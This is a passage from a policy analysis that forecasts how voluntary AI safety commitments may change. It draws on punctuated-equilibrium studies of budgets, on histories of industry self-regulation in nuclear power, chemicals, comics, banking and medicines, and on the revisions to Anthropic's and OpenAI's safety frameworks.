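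Jones and colleagues also found that local governments were less punctuated than national ones, but Workman and Thomas (2024), in *Measure Thrice, Punctuate Once*, report that local budgets in Appalachia, a largely rural and often poor region of the eastern United States, are about as punctuated as those of authoritarian regimes. In their data on West Virginia's 55 counties, they had to drop one observation, a change of 1.4 million per cent in Marion County's spending on capital projects. The smaller size of state governments is therefore not a good reason to expect their AI policy to change smoothly.

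The 2009 article described the pattern as a power law, which is a more specific claim than fat tails. Under a power law, each doubling in size makes changes rarer by the same factor. For example, if changes above 20 per cent are eight times as common as changes above 40 per cent, then changes above 40 per cent are eight times as common as changes above 80 per cent. A forecaster who trusted the power law could use the record of fairly large changes to estimate how often enormous ones happen.

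Fatke (2019), in *How to Assess Power Law Behavior Using Stochastic Process Methods*, gives good reasons not to conclude yet that budget changes follow a power law. Researchers had mostly plotted the changes on logarithmic scales and looked for a straight line, but several other distributions also look straight on such a plot. Fatke ran formal tests on three sets of 204 changes, one each for total, domestic and defence spending. The tests did not rule out a power law, but they did not favour it over three alternatives either, including the log-normal distribution, in which the most extreme values are rarer than under a power law. Only the largest changes can settle the question, and there are few of them. For total spending, 60 of the 204 were above the point where a power law might begin.

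The distribution of budget changes clearly has fatter tails than a bell curve. But nobody knows the exact shape of those tails, so nobody can use them to calculate the odds of a policy change larger than any on record.

### Whether costlier decisions are more punctuated

If friction causes punctuation, institutions where it is harder to act should have more punctuated outputs. Baumgartner, Breunig and colleagues (2009) tested this in *Punctuated Equilibrium in Comparative Perspective*, using 32 data series from the United States, Belgium and Denmark. They divided the series into inputs, such as elections and news coverage; policy processes, such as hearings, bills and laws; and budgets, which come at the end of a long sequence of decisions. Institutions in the same country face the same events, so differences in how punctuated their outputs are should come from how the institutions work.

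They concluded that all 32 series were more punctuated than a bell curve, and that punctuation increased from inputs to processes to budgets. The American figures support the first conclusion better than the second.

| American series | L-kurtosis |
|---|---|
| Bell curve, for comparison | 0.12 |
| Bills introduced in the House | 0.21 |
| Bills introduced in the Senate | 0.23 |
| Executive orders | 0.25 |
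| Laws | 0.25 |
| Senate hearings | 0.27 |
| *New York Times* stories | 0.28 |
| House hearings | 0.33 |
| Budget authority in 62 categories | 0.48 |
| Total federal spending | 0.54 |

Budgets have far higher L-kurtosis than the other series in the United States, Belgium and Denmark. Below the budgets, the ranking does not follow how hard it is to act. Executive orders and laws have the same score, though an executive order needs one signature and a law usually needs the approval of both chambers and the president. Hearings score slightly higher than laws, though a committee can hold a hearing much more easily than Congress can pass a law. Across the full American table, the four input series and the seven process series both average 0.26. Ordinary kurtosis does rise from the input series to the process series, but Baumgartner and colleagues consider L-kurtosis more accurate.

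Small differences in these scores may not mean much, because researchers disagree about how to measure punctuation. Workman and Thomas tested how much the choice matters by ranking their 55 counties with different measures. Switching from L-kurtosis to the Gini coefficient, better known as a measure of income inequality, moved a typical county by three or four places. Switching to a measure that fits a whole curve to the data moved it by 14 or 15. The wide gap between laws and budgets might remain under a different measure, but the smaller gap between laws and hearings might not.

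Counting laws could also hide some of the friction. The series records what share of each year's laws deals with each topic, so a sweeping law counts the same as a minor one. The 1950 expansion of Social Security would be a single law in this series, but it appears in the budget as two years of very large increases. Counts of laws show when Congress turns to a topic but may badly understate how much it then changes policy.

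The data only modestly support the prediction that a federal AI law would come more abruptly than hearings or executive orders on AI. The prediction may still be right, but the strongest evidence for it comes from spending decisions. That evidence may not apply to a law on frontier AI, which could impose large duties on companies while costing the government very little.

Friction also has sources other than the difficulty of reaching agreement. A dictator can act without a legislature's consent, so if that difficulty were the only source, budgets under dictators should change more smoothly. In *Budgetary Change in Authoritarian and Democratic Regimes* (2017), Baumgartner, Carammia and colleagues tested this with budgets from Brazil, Turkey, Russia and Malta, comparing freer and less free periods within each country. Budgets were more punctuated in the less free periods. The researchers argue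 that less free governments hear less about problems, because the press is weaker and citizens hide their views, so they respond later and more drastically.

On this view, a government that depends on companies for information about their models could be slow to notice a problem even if it had full power to act. Disclosure rules might make later policy changes less abrupt, if officials read the disclosures. Evidence from the four countries suggests this possibility but is far from a test of it.

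### Whether companies are any smoother

Epp (2015), in *Punctuated Equilibria in the Private Sector and the Stability of Market Systems*, found that spending by more than 1,200 private firms was about as punctuated as public budgets. On average, firms apparently resist change about as much as governments do, even though most of them face competitors and have no constitution dividing their powers. This is a reason to doubt that AI companies will revise their safety frameworks often and in small steps, which the theory seems to predict because they need nobody else's consent.

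Epp attributes this to deliberation, in which a group has to agree on what to do, whereas markets combine the choices of many people who decide independently. In three cases where control of an outcome passed between deliberation and a market, the punctuations were much smaller under the market. Epp similarly reports in a later book, *The Structure of Policy Change*, that major disruptions are remarkably rare where decisions combine many people's opinions.

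A company's managers and board deliberate over its safety framework, even if a market sets its share price. The framework might therefore barely change through several minor revisions and then change a great deal in a single one. Counting versions would not reveal this pattern, because nine new versions could contain nine similar changes or eight corrections and one rewrite. However, Epp studied company spending, and a framework is much easier to change than a budget that pays for staff and buildings.

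The type of issue also seems to matter. Segal and Baumgartner summarise a 2017 study by Epp and Baumgartner, which found that budget stability depends on institutional capacity, external crises and whether slow demographic trends drive the policy area. Pension officials, for example, can see the effects of an ageing population coming years ahead. Demand for AI regulation follows no such predictable trend, so officials may need unusual technical capacity to keep up with it. Epp argues that capacity can offset an issue's complexity by giving policymakers the resources to deal with new information.

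### Long runs that contain sudden jumps

These pooled distributions all leave out the order of the years, so five small increases in a row look the same as five scattered among cuts. This was part of Cashore and Howlett's objection to the theory.

Segal and Baumgartner analyzed budget changes in chronological order. They divided 3,699 annual changes in 60 categories of American federal spending from 1947 to 2014 into 1,043 runs of increases or decreases. A one-year reversal did not end a run if the next year's change more than made up for it. For example, changes of +3, +2, +5, −2, +4 and +2 form one run of six years. If the +4 had been +1, too little to make up for the −2, the run would have ended after three years.

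Nearly 65 per cent of the changes fell in runs of four years or more. Budgets grew more slowly in these runs, by a median of 6.8 per cent a year against 12.1 per cent in shorter runs. But over its full length, the median long run of growth more than doubled a budget, while the median short one raised it by 31 per cent.

The 65 per cent figure is weak evidence of real trends, because the rule allows so many reversals. By a rough calculation, the rule would also put about 65 per cent of changes in runs of four years or more if a coin toss decided the direction of each change and its size was random. Very long runs are better evidence. Runs of ten years or more contain 27 per cent of the changes, about twice as many as coin tosses would produce, and nearly all of these are runs of growth.

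The long runs are not much less punctuated than the short ones, though they should be if gradual change came from governments adjusting smoothly to their problems.

| Length of run | Number of changes | L-kurtosis |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 years | 807 | 0.555 |
| 3 years | 495 | 0.588 |
| 4 years | 480 | 0.528 |
| 5–6 years | 438 | 0.634 |
| 7–9 years | 466 | 0.629 |
| 10 years or more | 1,013 | 0.511 |

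Taken together, runs of four years or more score 0.584 and shorter ones 0.574. Some similarity is expected if chance produced many of the runs, since sorting changes at random would give each group much the same distribution. The longest runs are a harder test, and their score, though the lowest in the table, is still about four times that of a bell curve.

Six of the 202 long runs of growth produced half of the total growth, and Segal and Baumgartner call these six super-trends. Housing assistance is the most dramatic. In 2009 dollars, its budget grew about 23-fold in two decades, from $326 million in 1954 to $7.5 billion, and then nearly 20-fold to $147 billion by 1975. Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans, roughly quadrupled in the year before its seemingly steady growth from 1967 to 2014.

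Erosion and collapse differ mainly in pace, and this evidence makes them harder to separate than their definitions suggest. Safety commitments could weaken a little each year for several years, then lose most of their remaining force in a single month. That would look like a trend over the whole period but a collapse in that month alone. Both descriptions would be accurate, so classifying the outcome requires knowing how much of the total change happened in the largest step and whether the commitments were still working just before it.

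If companies loosen their frameworks slightly in three successive years, the budget record gives no reason to conclude that the process is gradual and that there will be time to respond. Twenty years of growth in housing assistance, for example, did not rule out a leap in the twenty-first year.

Gradual change can also make an arrangement last longer. Grace Skogstad's 1998 study of farm policy, which Segal and Baumgartner discuss, found that Europe's system of state support changed gradually in the 1990s and became more durable, while a more static American system was eventually overthrown. Segal and Baumgartner regard this kind of timely adjustment as the exception, because even budgets that move steadily in the right direction often lag behind the problem.

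Other studies suggest that policy may remain unsettled after a punctuation, or sudden large change. Scott Robinson and colleagues found that a budget that had recently had a punctuation was more likely to have another. Carla Flink and Robinson examined more than 1,000 Texas school districts over nearly twenty years and found that many punctuations were immediately followed by a change in the opposite direction. A sudden federal AI law might therefore be amended or reversed over several years before policy stabilized.

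### What carries over to AI commitments

Government AI policy will probably follow the same pattern as budgets and agendas, with mostly small changes and occasional very large ones. This fat-tailed pattern appears in so many countries, institutions and periods that it would be surprising if AI policy were an exception. It suggests that federal policy will most likely change little in the coming year, and that a drastic change is more likely, and a moderate one somewhat less likely, than a bell curve would predict. The case is weaker for companies' own promises, because it depends on treating a safety framework as similar to a firm's budget, and nobody has yet measured enough framework revisions to check.

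A fat-tailed distribution shows how large changes are across many policies but not when they happen, so it does not show when the AI commitments might be replaced. The AI record gives only a loose upper limit on the yearly rate of replacement. No binding federal law has replaced the commitments in the 3.4 years since July 2023. If replacement has a constant rate of r per year, the chance of no replacement in t years is e^(−rt). Setting this to 5 per cent for 3.4 years gives r = ln(20)/3.4, or about 0.9 a year.

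A rate above 0.9 a year would have made such a long quiet period quite unlikely, but the record is compatible with any lower rate, including zero. At 0.9 a year, the chance of replacement would be 59 per cent within twelve months and about 85 per cent by late January 2029. The upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of quiet years, so it would fall to 0.3 only after ten years without a federal law, and to 0.1 after thirty.

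The limit also applies only to the average rate so far. If pressure has been building since 2023, the current rate could be higher.

Kurtosis also cannot be used to predict the direction of a change, because it would be exactly the same if every increase in a dataset became a cut of the same size and every cut an increase. American spending on space flight grew from $370 million in 1955 to $28 billion in 1965, in 2009 dollars, and then fell by 66 per cent between 1966 and 1975. An analyst who knew in 1965 only that space budgets were prone to large changes could not have predicted which way the next one would go. Likewise, fat tails give no reason to expect a strict federal AI law rather than a federal law that stops the states from regulating.

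It is also hard to infer the cause of policy changes from their pattern. Baumgartner and colleagues acknowledge that cascades could produce the same pattern as friction. In West Virginia, Workman and Thomas found extreme punctuation in both flourishing and very poor counties. They suggest that the poor counties lack money, so their budgets barely change until a state or federal grant arrives. That process is very different from a legislature ignoring a problem until it becomes a crisis.

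Policy changes can have fat tails even without any delay or overreaction. *Heavy-Tailed Policy Changes* points out that the usual argument depends on events varying by about the same amount from one period to the next, and that this is not true of measures such as opinion polls. Suppose a government always responds exactly in proportion to events, and events follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 in nine years out of ten and 5 in the tenth. Its policy changes, pooled across years, would have a kurtosis of about 16.

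This possibility is serious for AI, where a quiet year can precede a year of several major advances. If federal policy stayed still through 2027 and changed greatly in 2028, a reader could not tell from the two figures whether Congress had let a problem grow or had responded when something important happened. That would require a separate record of the danger itself, like the "reality checks" that Baumgartner and Jones collected for nuclear power.

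## What happened to self-regulation in other industries

The evidence on what happens after an industry promises to police itself consists mostly of individual histories, since budget records describe only how governments change policy in general. Five American industries together reached all four outcomes. Self-regulation has lasted in nuclear power and chemicals, though it performed poorly in chemicals. It eroded in comic books, collapsed in investment banking and was replaced by law in medicines.

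Industries usually begin to regulate themselves in response to pressure. Nash studied the environmental codes that American trade associations impose on their members and found them only in industries that the public and government distrusted or thought inherently unsafe. What happens to a self-regulation scheme later depends partly on whether the pressure lasts.

### Nuclear power, with a regulator behind it

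Nine months after the accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979, American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another's plants. Critics had by then broken up the industry's monopoly over nuclear policy. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) still licensed and inspected every plant, so INPO added to government regulation rather than replacing it.

*Changing Business as Usual* (2011), a chapter of the national commission's report on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, describes how the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) works. Every two years, a team of about twenty people spends two weeks at each site, as part of a review that takes five or six weeks. About a third of the team are permanent inspectors, and the rest are on loan from the industry. INPO then grades the site from 1, the best, to 5, which triggers a shutdown. INPO never makes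 the grades public, but once a year its president reads them all out to the utilities' chief executives in a closed room, and any executive whose plant has a 4 must explain why on the spot.

A bad grade embarrasses a utility and also costs it money, because the utilities' mutual insurer considers the grades when it sets premiums. The insurer would probably withdraw cover from a company that left INPO. Federal law also makes all reactor operators share liability, by requiring each of them to contribute if the damage from one accident exceeds that plant's own insurance.

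Even so, in INPO's most famous case, peer pressure worked only after the regulator stepped in. From December 1984, INPO's inspectors reported serious problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where some employees were sleeping on the job. INPO sent letters and more inspectors, but for years the owner did not do enough. The NRC then ordered the plant to shut down, and an INPO panel condemned the owner's plan for restarting it. Several top executives lost their jobs in 1988.

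The industry's record has improved a good deal since the 1980s, with far fewer emergency shutdowns, but it is hard to say how much INPO contributed. Every nuclear utility is a member, so researchers have no non-members for comparison, and the NRC regulated the same plants throughout. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has also questioned whether an inspector funded by the industry can be impartial.

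INPO now faces its first serious membership problem. Camacho (2026), in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, reports that only one of nine companies in a federal pilot programme for new reactors had joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers. Most of the others have not refused to join. One hoped to join this year, and an adviser to another said it was too early to commit before the company knew how the NRC would oversee small reactors. But companies that have never run a reactor have not seen the benefits of membership, and some regard it as red tape.

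The regulator is pulling back at the same time. NRC's *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026) announced changes that cut routine inspection hours by 38 per cent, and Camacho reports that the agency's chair has defended fewer inspections by pointing to the industry's strong safety culture. This reasoning is somewhat circular, since the industry's self-policing became strong with an active regulator behind it. However, the NRC still has its legal powers, including the power to close a plant.

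### Chemicals, where a weak programme survived

In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Canadian chemical companies launched the Responsible Care programme the next year, and the main American trade association adopted it in October 1989. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, cite polls in which favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 to 14 per cent between 1980 and 1990. People living away from the plants did not distinguish one chemical company from another, so a careful company could not protect its reputation alone.

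Responsible Care had six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes required companies to have certain procedures and staff but set no limits on pollution. For example, a company had to keep reducing its waste but chose by how much. Each company assessed its own progress and sent the result to the association, which could expel members but had never expelled one for failing to meet the requirements. A member of the association's board called this approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

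To find out whether the programme worked, King and Lenox used emissions reports for 1987 to 1996 from 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms. Companies had to file these reports under a 1986 law that Congress passed in response to Bhopal. The researchers weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of the most dangerous counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of the mildest. They then estimated how much a plant of a given size and type would normally emit each year, and scored each plant by how far above or below that estimate its emissions were. A firm's score was the average of its plants' scores, with larger plants given more weight. They used these scores to compare how quickly members and non-members improved.

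Dirtier firms were more likely to join, and members improved more slowly than non-members. The second finding is less certain because it disappeared in a stricter test that compared each firm with itself over time. However, that test relied only on firms that joined or left during the period, and membership grew only from 130 to 160. It is safer to conclude that the study found no sign that membership made firms cleaner.

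The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade. Progress sped up after 1990, but only among non-members. King and Lenox suggest the programme may have drawn attention to the companies outside it. The 1986 law may also have helped, since it let anyone look up what a plant released.

King and Lenox argue that a polluter can use membership in a self-regulation program to conceal poor performance. If careful and careless companies are both members, outsiders find it harder to tell them apart. A careless company also gains some protection after an accident, because it can show that it followed common practice. AI safety frameworks pose the same risk, because a company can publish one without doing much to implement it.

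The study covers routine emissions rather than accidents like Bhopal, so the programme could have made disasters less likely without the study detecting it. Accidents are also too rare to reveal much about a single firm. The oil spill commission took a more favourable view of Responsible Care, citing research that describes how executives from leading firms pressed laggards at industry meetings to follow the codes. That research does not compare members' emissions with those of non-members.

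Responsible Care continued despite poor results. An industry representative told Duke University's student newspaper that the association had replaced the old codes and added a security programme with third-party verification (Duke Chronicle, *Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002). King has since written in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation* (Tuck School of Business) that, according to a federal report, his research with Lenox helped improve Responsible Care. The programme may have survived partly because it required so little that no member had much reason to leave.

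### Comic books, left by one publisher after another

American comic-book publishers set up the Comics Code Authority in 1954, during a panic about comics and juvenile delinquency that had reached the Senate. According to Nyberg's history of the code, the industry paid censors to review comics before publication, and only comics that passed could carry a seal on the cover. No law required the seal, but it mattered because distributors and shops did not want to sell comics without it.

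Syracuse University Libraries' *The Comics Code Authority* describes how the Code lost its force. Publishers, especially Marvel, pressed for looser rules and got them in 1971 and 1989. Meanwhile, changes in distribution let creators reach readers without the Code's seal. Marvel left in 2001, after the Authority refused to approve a violent issue of *X-Force*, and began rating its own comics. The last two members, DC and Archie, left in 2011.

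The code eroded over the forty years after its rules were first loosened, and no disaster or scandal set this off. Marvel's exit did not start a rush, since the code lasted another ten years. The outcome was not obviously bad, as many people would say the code had censored harmless stories. But the case shows that checking every product in advance, which is more than any AI company has promised to let outsiders do, cannot hold a scheme together once members lose little by leaving. Marvel replaced the code with a standard that it wrote and applied itself, and AI safety frameworks also began as standards that companies wrote and applied themselves.

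### Investment banks, where supervision ended in days

In 2004 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) began to supervise the largest investment banks as whole companies. It had legal authority over only their brokerage arms, so participation was voluntary. According to SEC Actions' *The Collapse of Bear Stearns And The SEC’s Requests For Additional Authority*, the banks joined because doing so allowed their European operations to avoid oversight by the European Union.

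Bear Stearns nearly failed in March 2008 and sold itself to JPMorgan Chase. Lehman Brothers went bankrupt on 15 September, and within days the surviving banks were moving under Federal Reserve supervision as parts of bank holding companies. On 23 September the SEC's chairman, Christopher Cox, told the Senate that the programme had been "purely voluntary" (Cox, 2008, *Testimony Concerning Turmoil in U.S. Credit Markets*). He announced its end three days later, when it had no banks left to supervise.

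The programme closed eleven days after Lehman's bankruptcy and a little over six months after the rescue of Bear Stearns. If Bear Stearns counts as the first break, the closure falls just outside the six-month limit that the opening section sets for a collapse. Lehman's bankruptcy seems the more sensible choice, because the SEC had continued to supervise the remaining banks until then and had tightened its standards.

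The SEC's *Statement of Chairman Cox on IG Reports Regarding CSE Program* (2008) concluded that "voluntary regulation does not work" because banks could leave the programme whenever they liked. This conclusion served Cox's interests because it put much of the blame on Congress for not giving his agency more power. The SEC's own inspector general also criticised how the agency had run the programme. Cox conceded in his testimony that the programme had borrowed its capital standards from commercial banking, where supervision was compulsory and the results were similarly bad. The standards would probably have failed even if Congress had made them binding.

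The programme's voluntary status helps explain why it ended so quickly. Congress did not have to repeal anything, and a compulsory system already existed alongside the programme. The federal self-governance arrangement for AI is just as easy to end, but no federal agency has a licensing system ready for AI companies.

### Medicines, where disasters turned drafts into law

Before 1938, American companies could sell a new medicine without showing that it was safe. A 1906 law banned mislabelled and adulterated medicines, and the American Medical Association ran a voluntary scheme that approved reputable products. In 1937, one manufacturer sold an antibacterial drug, sulfanilamide, dissolved in a poisonous solvent, killing more than 100 people. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could seize the product only because its label called it an "elixir", which falsely implied that it contained alcohol.

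Congress had been considering a new drug bill since 1933 without passing it. Earlier versions concentrated on labelling, advertising and adulteration. After the deaths, Congress added a requirement that companies submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. President Roosevelt signed the bill as the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act in June 1938, about eight months after the deaths.

The 1962 law came faster. Senator Estes Kefauver had opened hearings on the drug industry in December 1959 and introduced a bill in 1961, largely to bring down prices. In July 1962 the press reported that an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, had kept thalidomide off the American market. The drug had caused severe birth defects, mostly in Europe. President Kennedy signed the amended bill in October, less than three months later. It required companies to prove that new drugs worked but left out most of the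 price measures Kefauver wanted.

The political scientist Daniel Carpenter traces much of the 1962 law to the years before thalidomide. *Reputation and Power* (2010), his history of the FDA, describes how officials were already considering in the 1950s whether drugs worked, even though the statute covered only safety. The public reaction to thalidomide produced the votes to pass the law, but Congress was partly writing existing practice into it. This also explains why the most important new rule was about effectiveness, although the disaster was about safety and existing law had been strong enough to keep thalidomide off the American market.

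Neither law replaced a purely voluntary system, and the 1962 law mostly strengthened a system that was already compulsory. Both are therefore better evidence of how Congress legislates after a disaster than of how voluntary commitments end.

### Crises of different sizes

Researchers at Chatham House, a policy institute in London, found no simple relationship between the size of a disaster and whether governments act, though the drug laws might suggest that a big enough disaster forces them to. In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) used interviews and published research to compare responses to three global crises.

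The financial crisis of 2007–08 destroyed more than $2 trillion of asset value and led to new capital rules for banks in most major economies. WannaCry, a cyberattack in 2017, infected more than 200,000 computers in a day, disrupted British hospitals and cost an estimated $8 billion worldwide. Britain centralised its response to cyberattacks afterwards, but little changed internationally. The COVID-19 pandemic killed at least 7 million people, and perhaps several times as many, but led to hardly any lasting international system for dealing with the next pandemic.

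Wilkinson and colleagues identify four conditions that the financial crisis met and COVID-19 did not: the harm fell on all the major powers at once, capable institutions already existed, people broadly agreed on the cause, and someone had the authority to act quickly. If they are right, an AI disaster whose cause companies and governments dispute might lead to less change than a smaller one with an obvious cause. For example, experts could argue for months over whether a model or its human user was responsible for an attack.

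They also recommend preparing agreements in advance. Their example is a 2016 amendment to the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer. The American-led draft, which covered a group of refrigerant gases, was ready years before countries adopted it. A shift in political alignment was enough for countries to agree, so a ready draft can be useful even without a crisis.

Three crises are too few to show that all four conditions are necessary, and the researchers chose them to illustrate different kinds of response. They also studied cooperation between countries. A federal AI law would not need the harm to fall equally on every major power, just as the 1938 drug law did not.

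### Which conditions separate the outcomes

Four conditions recur in these histories: a credible threat from a regulator, a small number of firms, shared liability or reputation, and a replacement ready to use.

| Case | What happened and how fast | Who could punish defectors | Few firms? | Did one firm's failure hurt the others? | Was a replacement ready? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | INPO founded within nine months of the accident, still operating 47 years later | The NRC, the insurer and other chief executives | Yes | Yes | The NRC could have done more itself |
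| Chemicals | US programme nearly five years after Bhopal; survived weak results | The trade association, which expelled nobody | No | Yes, in reputation | In part: a disclosure law passed in 1986 |
| Comic books | Rules loosened from 1971, last members left in 2011 | Distributors and shops, less and less | Yes | At first | No federal law |
| Investment banks | Programme closed eleven days after Lehman failed | Nobody, if a bank chose to leave | Yes | Yes | Yes, banking supervision |
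| Medicines, 1938 | Law about eight months after the deaths | The FDA, for mislabelling and adulteration | No | In part | Yes, a bill from 1933 |
| Medicines, 1962 | Law within three months of the news | The FDA, on safety | No | In part | Yes, a bill from 1961 |

The threat of punishment by a regulator seems to matter most for whether companies keep their promises. INPO had a regulator that could close a plant, while Responsible Care had none that would punish a member for ignoring the codes. King and Lenox draw the same contrast and propose that self-regulation needs penalties from informed outsiders. But the threat does not predict nearly as well whether a program survives, because Responsible Care lasted without it.

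After the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled about 11 million gallons of oil off Alaska in 1989, oil companies promised to spend significant sums on research into cleaning up spills, and Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. The law remained in force, but according to *Changing Business as Usual*, the companies' research commitments "were soon forgotten as memories dimmed".

Having few firms did not predict how these schemes turned out. A small group should find it easier to agree on rules and notice cheating, as the utilities did. But the SEC's programme also had only a handful of banks, and a few large publishers dominated comics. And each departure matters more when a scheme has few members. In chemicals, 10 of the 160 members could have left without anyone doubting that the programme still existed.

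Shared liability also has limited value for self-regulation. Nuclear utilities and investment banks both had good reason to fear one another's mistakes, since a nuclear accident anywhere could turn the public against every plant, and the failure of one investment bank made lenders afraid of the rest. The utilities could inspect one another and press a poor performer to improve, but the banks had no equivalent way to learn what risks their rivals were taking. Firms that share only a reputation can also protect it through public relations, without reducing the danger.

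The fourth condition, a ready replacement, fits the fast changes best. The banks moved into an existing system within days, and both drug laws began as bills that Congress had already worked on. Change was slower for coal ash, the toxic residue from coal-fired power stations. Political opposition had blocked regulation, so utilities managed the ash under a voluntary plan. In December 2008 a dam in Tennessee burst and released more than a billion gallons of it, but the Environmental Protection Agency did not issue national rules until December 2014.

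A draft bill is clearly not enough to get a law passed, since the 1933 drug bill stalled for four years. A draft also doesn't determine what the law will say. Congress added the safety requirement to the first bill and removed the price controls from the second. Supporters who hope a disaster will lead Congress to pass an AI bill should expect Congress to change the bill in response to the disaster as well.

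How much a company loses by leaving may explain survival better than any of these four conditions. A utility that left INPO would risk losing its insurance, and a comic-book publisher that left the code at first risked losing its distributors. The code weakened once publishers could sell comics by other routes. Responsible Care was a condition of membership in the trade association, so leaving it meant giving up the association's other benefits. The investment banks would have faced European supervision if they had left, but their programme ended because the banks failed or changed legal form, which no penalty for leaving could have prevented.

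### How far a few famous cases support a forecast

This explanation fits the cases well partly because it comes from them. A fair test would use other industries, chosen before anyone knew how their schemes ended.

Four yes-or-no conditions can combine in sixteen ways, and the table's six rows cover at most six of them. The two drug laws share an industry, an agency and most of the conditions, so they are closer to one case than two. With so few cases, nobody can work out how much each condition contributed, or whether some matter only together.

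Selection bias is a bigger problem, as it was in the early studies of policy monopolies. Historians write about thalidomide because it changed the law, and the oil spill commission studied INPO because it wanted a model that worked. Suppose Congress passed ten laws after disasters, all from existing drafts, while another ninety drafts also met a disaster but never became law. A draft that met a disaster would have only a one in ten chance of becoming law, but a study of the ten laws alone would miss the ninety failures. Coal ash and COVID-19 help a little, because the expected rules came late or not at all after those disasters.

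Even a perfect record in a few cases would prove little, and the same is true of the AI commitments' three quiet years. King and Lenox are also cautious about their own work, which covered thousands of plants but only one programme.

These histories are more useful for ruling out simple claims than for supporting them. Self-regulation can last for decades and be demanding, as INPO shows, but a scheme can also last without demanding much, as Responsible Care has. The financial crisis shows that promises don't always fade slowly enough for governments to notice, and coal ash shows that a disaster doesn't always bring rules quickly.

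### Where AI companies differ

AI companies have fewer reasons than nuclear utilities to police one another. Most utilities had local customers who could not switch to a rival, and regulation limited how much they competed. If an AI company has a serious accident, its customers may move to a rival's model. Rivals could then gain from the accident if the public blamed that company and not the whole industry. It is unclear whether the public would make that distinction, and the chemical industry's experience suggests that it may not.

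Competition also makes inspection harder. When the oil spill commission considered an INPO for offshore drilling, the official who regulated the industry warned that companies might not want to reveal confidential technology to one another's inspectors. ExxonMobil's chief executive added that his industry kept moving to new places and technologies, whereas nuclear plants stay in one place and use a few known designs. Both objections are stronger for frontier AI, where a single visit could reveal valuable research and the inspected model might be out of date within months. Using outside auditors avoids showing research to competitors, but poor audit results still need consequences. INPO's grades matter because an insurer charges more for poor ones and a regulator can act on serious problems.

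Nearly all these schemes are vulnerable to new entrants. The company behind the 1937 poisonings did not need the medical association's approval, and today's reactor start-ups do not need INPO's. Established companies that agree to be careful cannot bind a newcomer who sees the agreement as a burden. This is a particular problem in AI, where newcomers can catch up quickly and some are in other countries.

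Utilities and chemical companies organised themselves after a disaster had frightened them, but AI companies made their first promises in 2023 without such a shock and have not had one since. One might strengthen their commitments. After Three Mile Island, the presidential commission asked for stricter government standards and for an industry body to police the industry's own standards, and utilities set up INPO within two months of its report. If an AI disaster led to a similar body but no new law, Washington would still be relying on the companies' promises, and the outcome would count as persistence even though the promises had become much more demanding.

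## How the commitments have been kept, revised and dropped since 2023

Responsible Care survived partly because it required so little of chemical companies, so the survival of the AI commitments is by itself weak evidence of their strength. AI companies publish each new version of their safety frameworks, so anyone can compare them to see which promises have become stricter and which looser. Checking whether the companies kept those promises is much harder, since nearly all the evidence comes from the companies themselves.

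### Anthropic's promise to stop

Anthropic made the clearest early promise to pause training. Its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 defined a series of AI Safety Levels, loosely modelled on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. Each level had its own safeguards, and Anthropic would pause if a model was about to need stronger safeguards than those in place.

The company rewrote the policy in October 2024. Among other changes, it doubled the maximum interval between routine rounds of testing from three months to six, saying it wanted to avoid rushed tests. It also admitted a few lapses under the old version, such as finishing one set of tests three days late. The delay hardly mattered for safety, and no outsider could have discovered it. But under the new interval, tests finished on the same day would have been almost three months early.

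Version 2.2, effective from 14 May 2025, made a narrower change. Anthropic's third safety level requires security strong enough to stop most thieves from stealing a model's weights. Anthropic no longer required this security to stop sophisticated insiders, meaning staff who have or can get lasting access to the systems that handle the weights. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it had placed under third-level safeguards. A critic could fairly say that Anthropic weakened the requirement just before it had to meet it. Anthropic could reply that it applied the safeguards before it was sure the model needed them, and had them ready on the day of release.

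The largest change came on 24 February 2026, with version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. According to the AI Monitor's *The Voluntary Brake*, earlier versions barred Anthropic from training or deploying a model capable of catastrophic harm unless the necessary safeguards were already in place. Version 3.0 replaced that rule with Frontier Safety Roadmaps, which set out planned safeguards, and regular Risk Reports. It also tied Anthropic's commitments more closely to what rival companies do. *TIME* reported the same day that Anthropic was dropping its central safety pledge, but would still delay development if its leaders believed both that it was ahead of its rivals and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

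Anthropic argued that a careful developer's pause can backfire if careless developers continue, because they then set the pace and the careful one loses the chance to study the most capable models and make them safer. The AI Monitor takes this argument seriously but argues that it exposes a weakness in every voluntary commitment. A company that can drop its own duty to stop will be most tempted to do so when stopping is expensive, which is also when the duty matters most.

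Adding a condition to a promise can only reduce the situations in which it applies. Under the old rule, Anthropic had to stop if its safeguards were inadequate. If it must also be in the lead, it has no duty to stop when it is in second place, however dangerous its model.

How much was lost with version 3.0 depends on whether Anthropic would have kept the old promise under pressure. If it would have rewritten the rule anyway the first time it was hard to follow, version 3.0 mostly made public how weak the promise already was. Outsiders cannot tell, because the public record up to February 2026 contains no case in which the rule forced the company to stop training.

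Five of the nine versions METR lists date from 2026. They vary widely in importance. One removed the central promise, and another redefined a single class of thief. This looks more like the uneven pattern Epp found in company spending than like steady adjustment, although one company's history is weak evidence for a general rule.

### Safeguards that depend on rivals

OpenAI had already made some of its safeguards conditional on what its rivals did. In the first version of its Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, it rated models from low to critical in four areas: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and the ability to act autonomously. It would release a model only if safeguards brought the rating down to medium or below, and it would stop developing one that remained critical.

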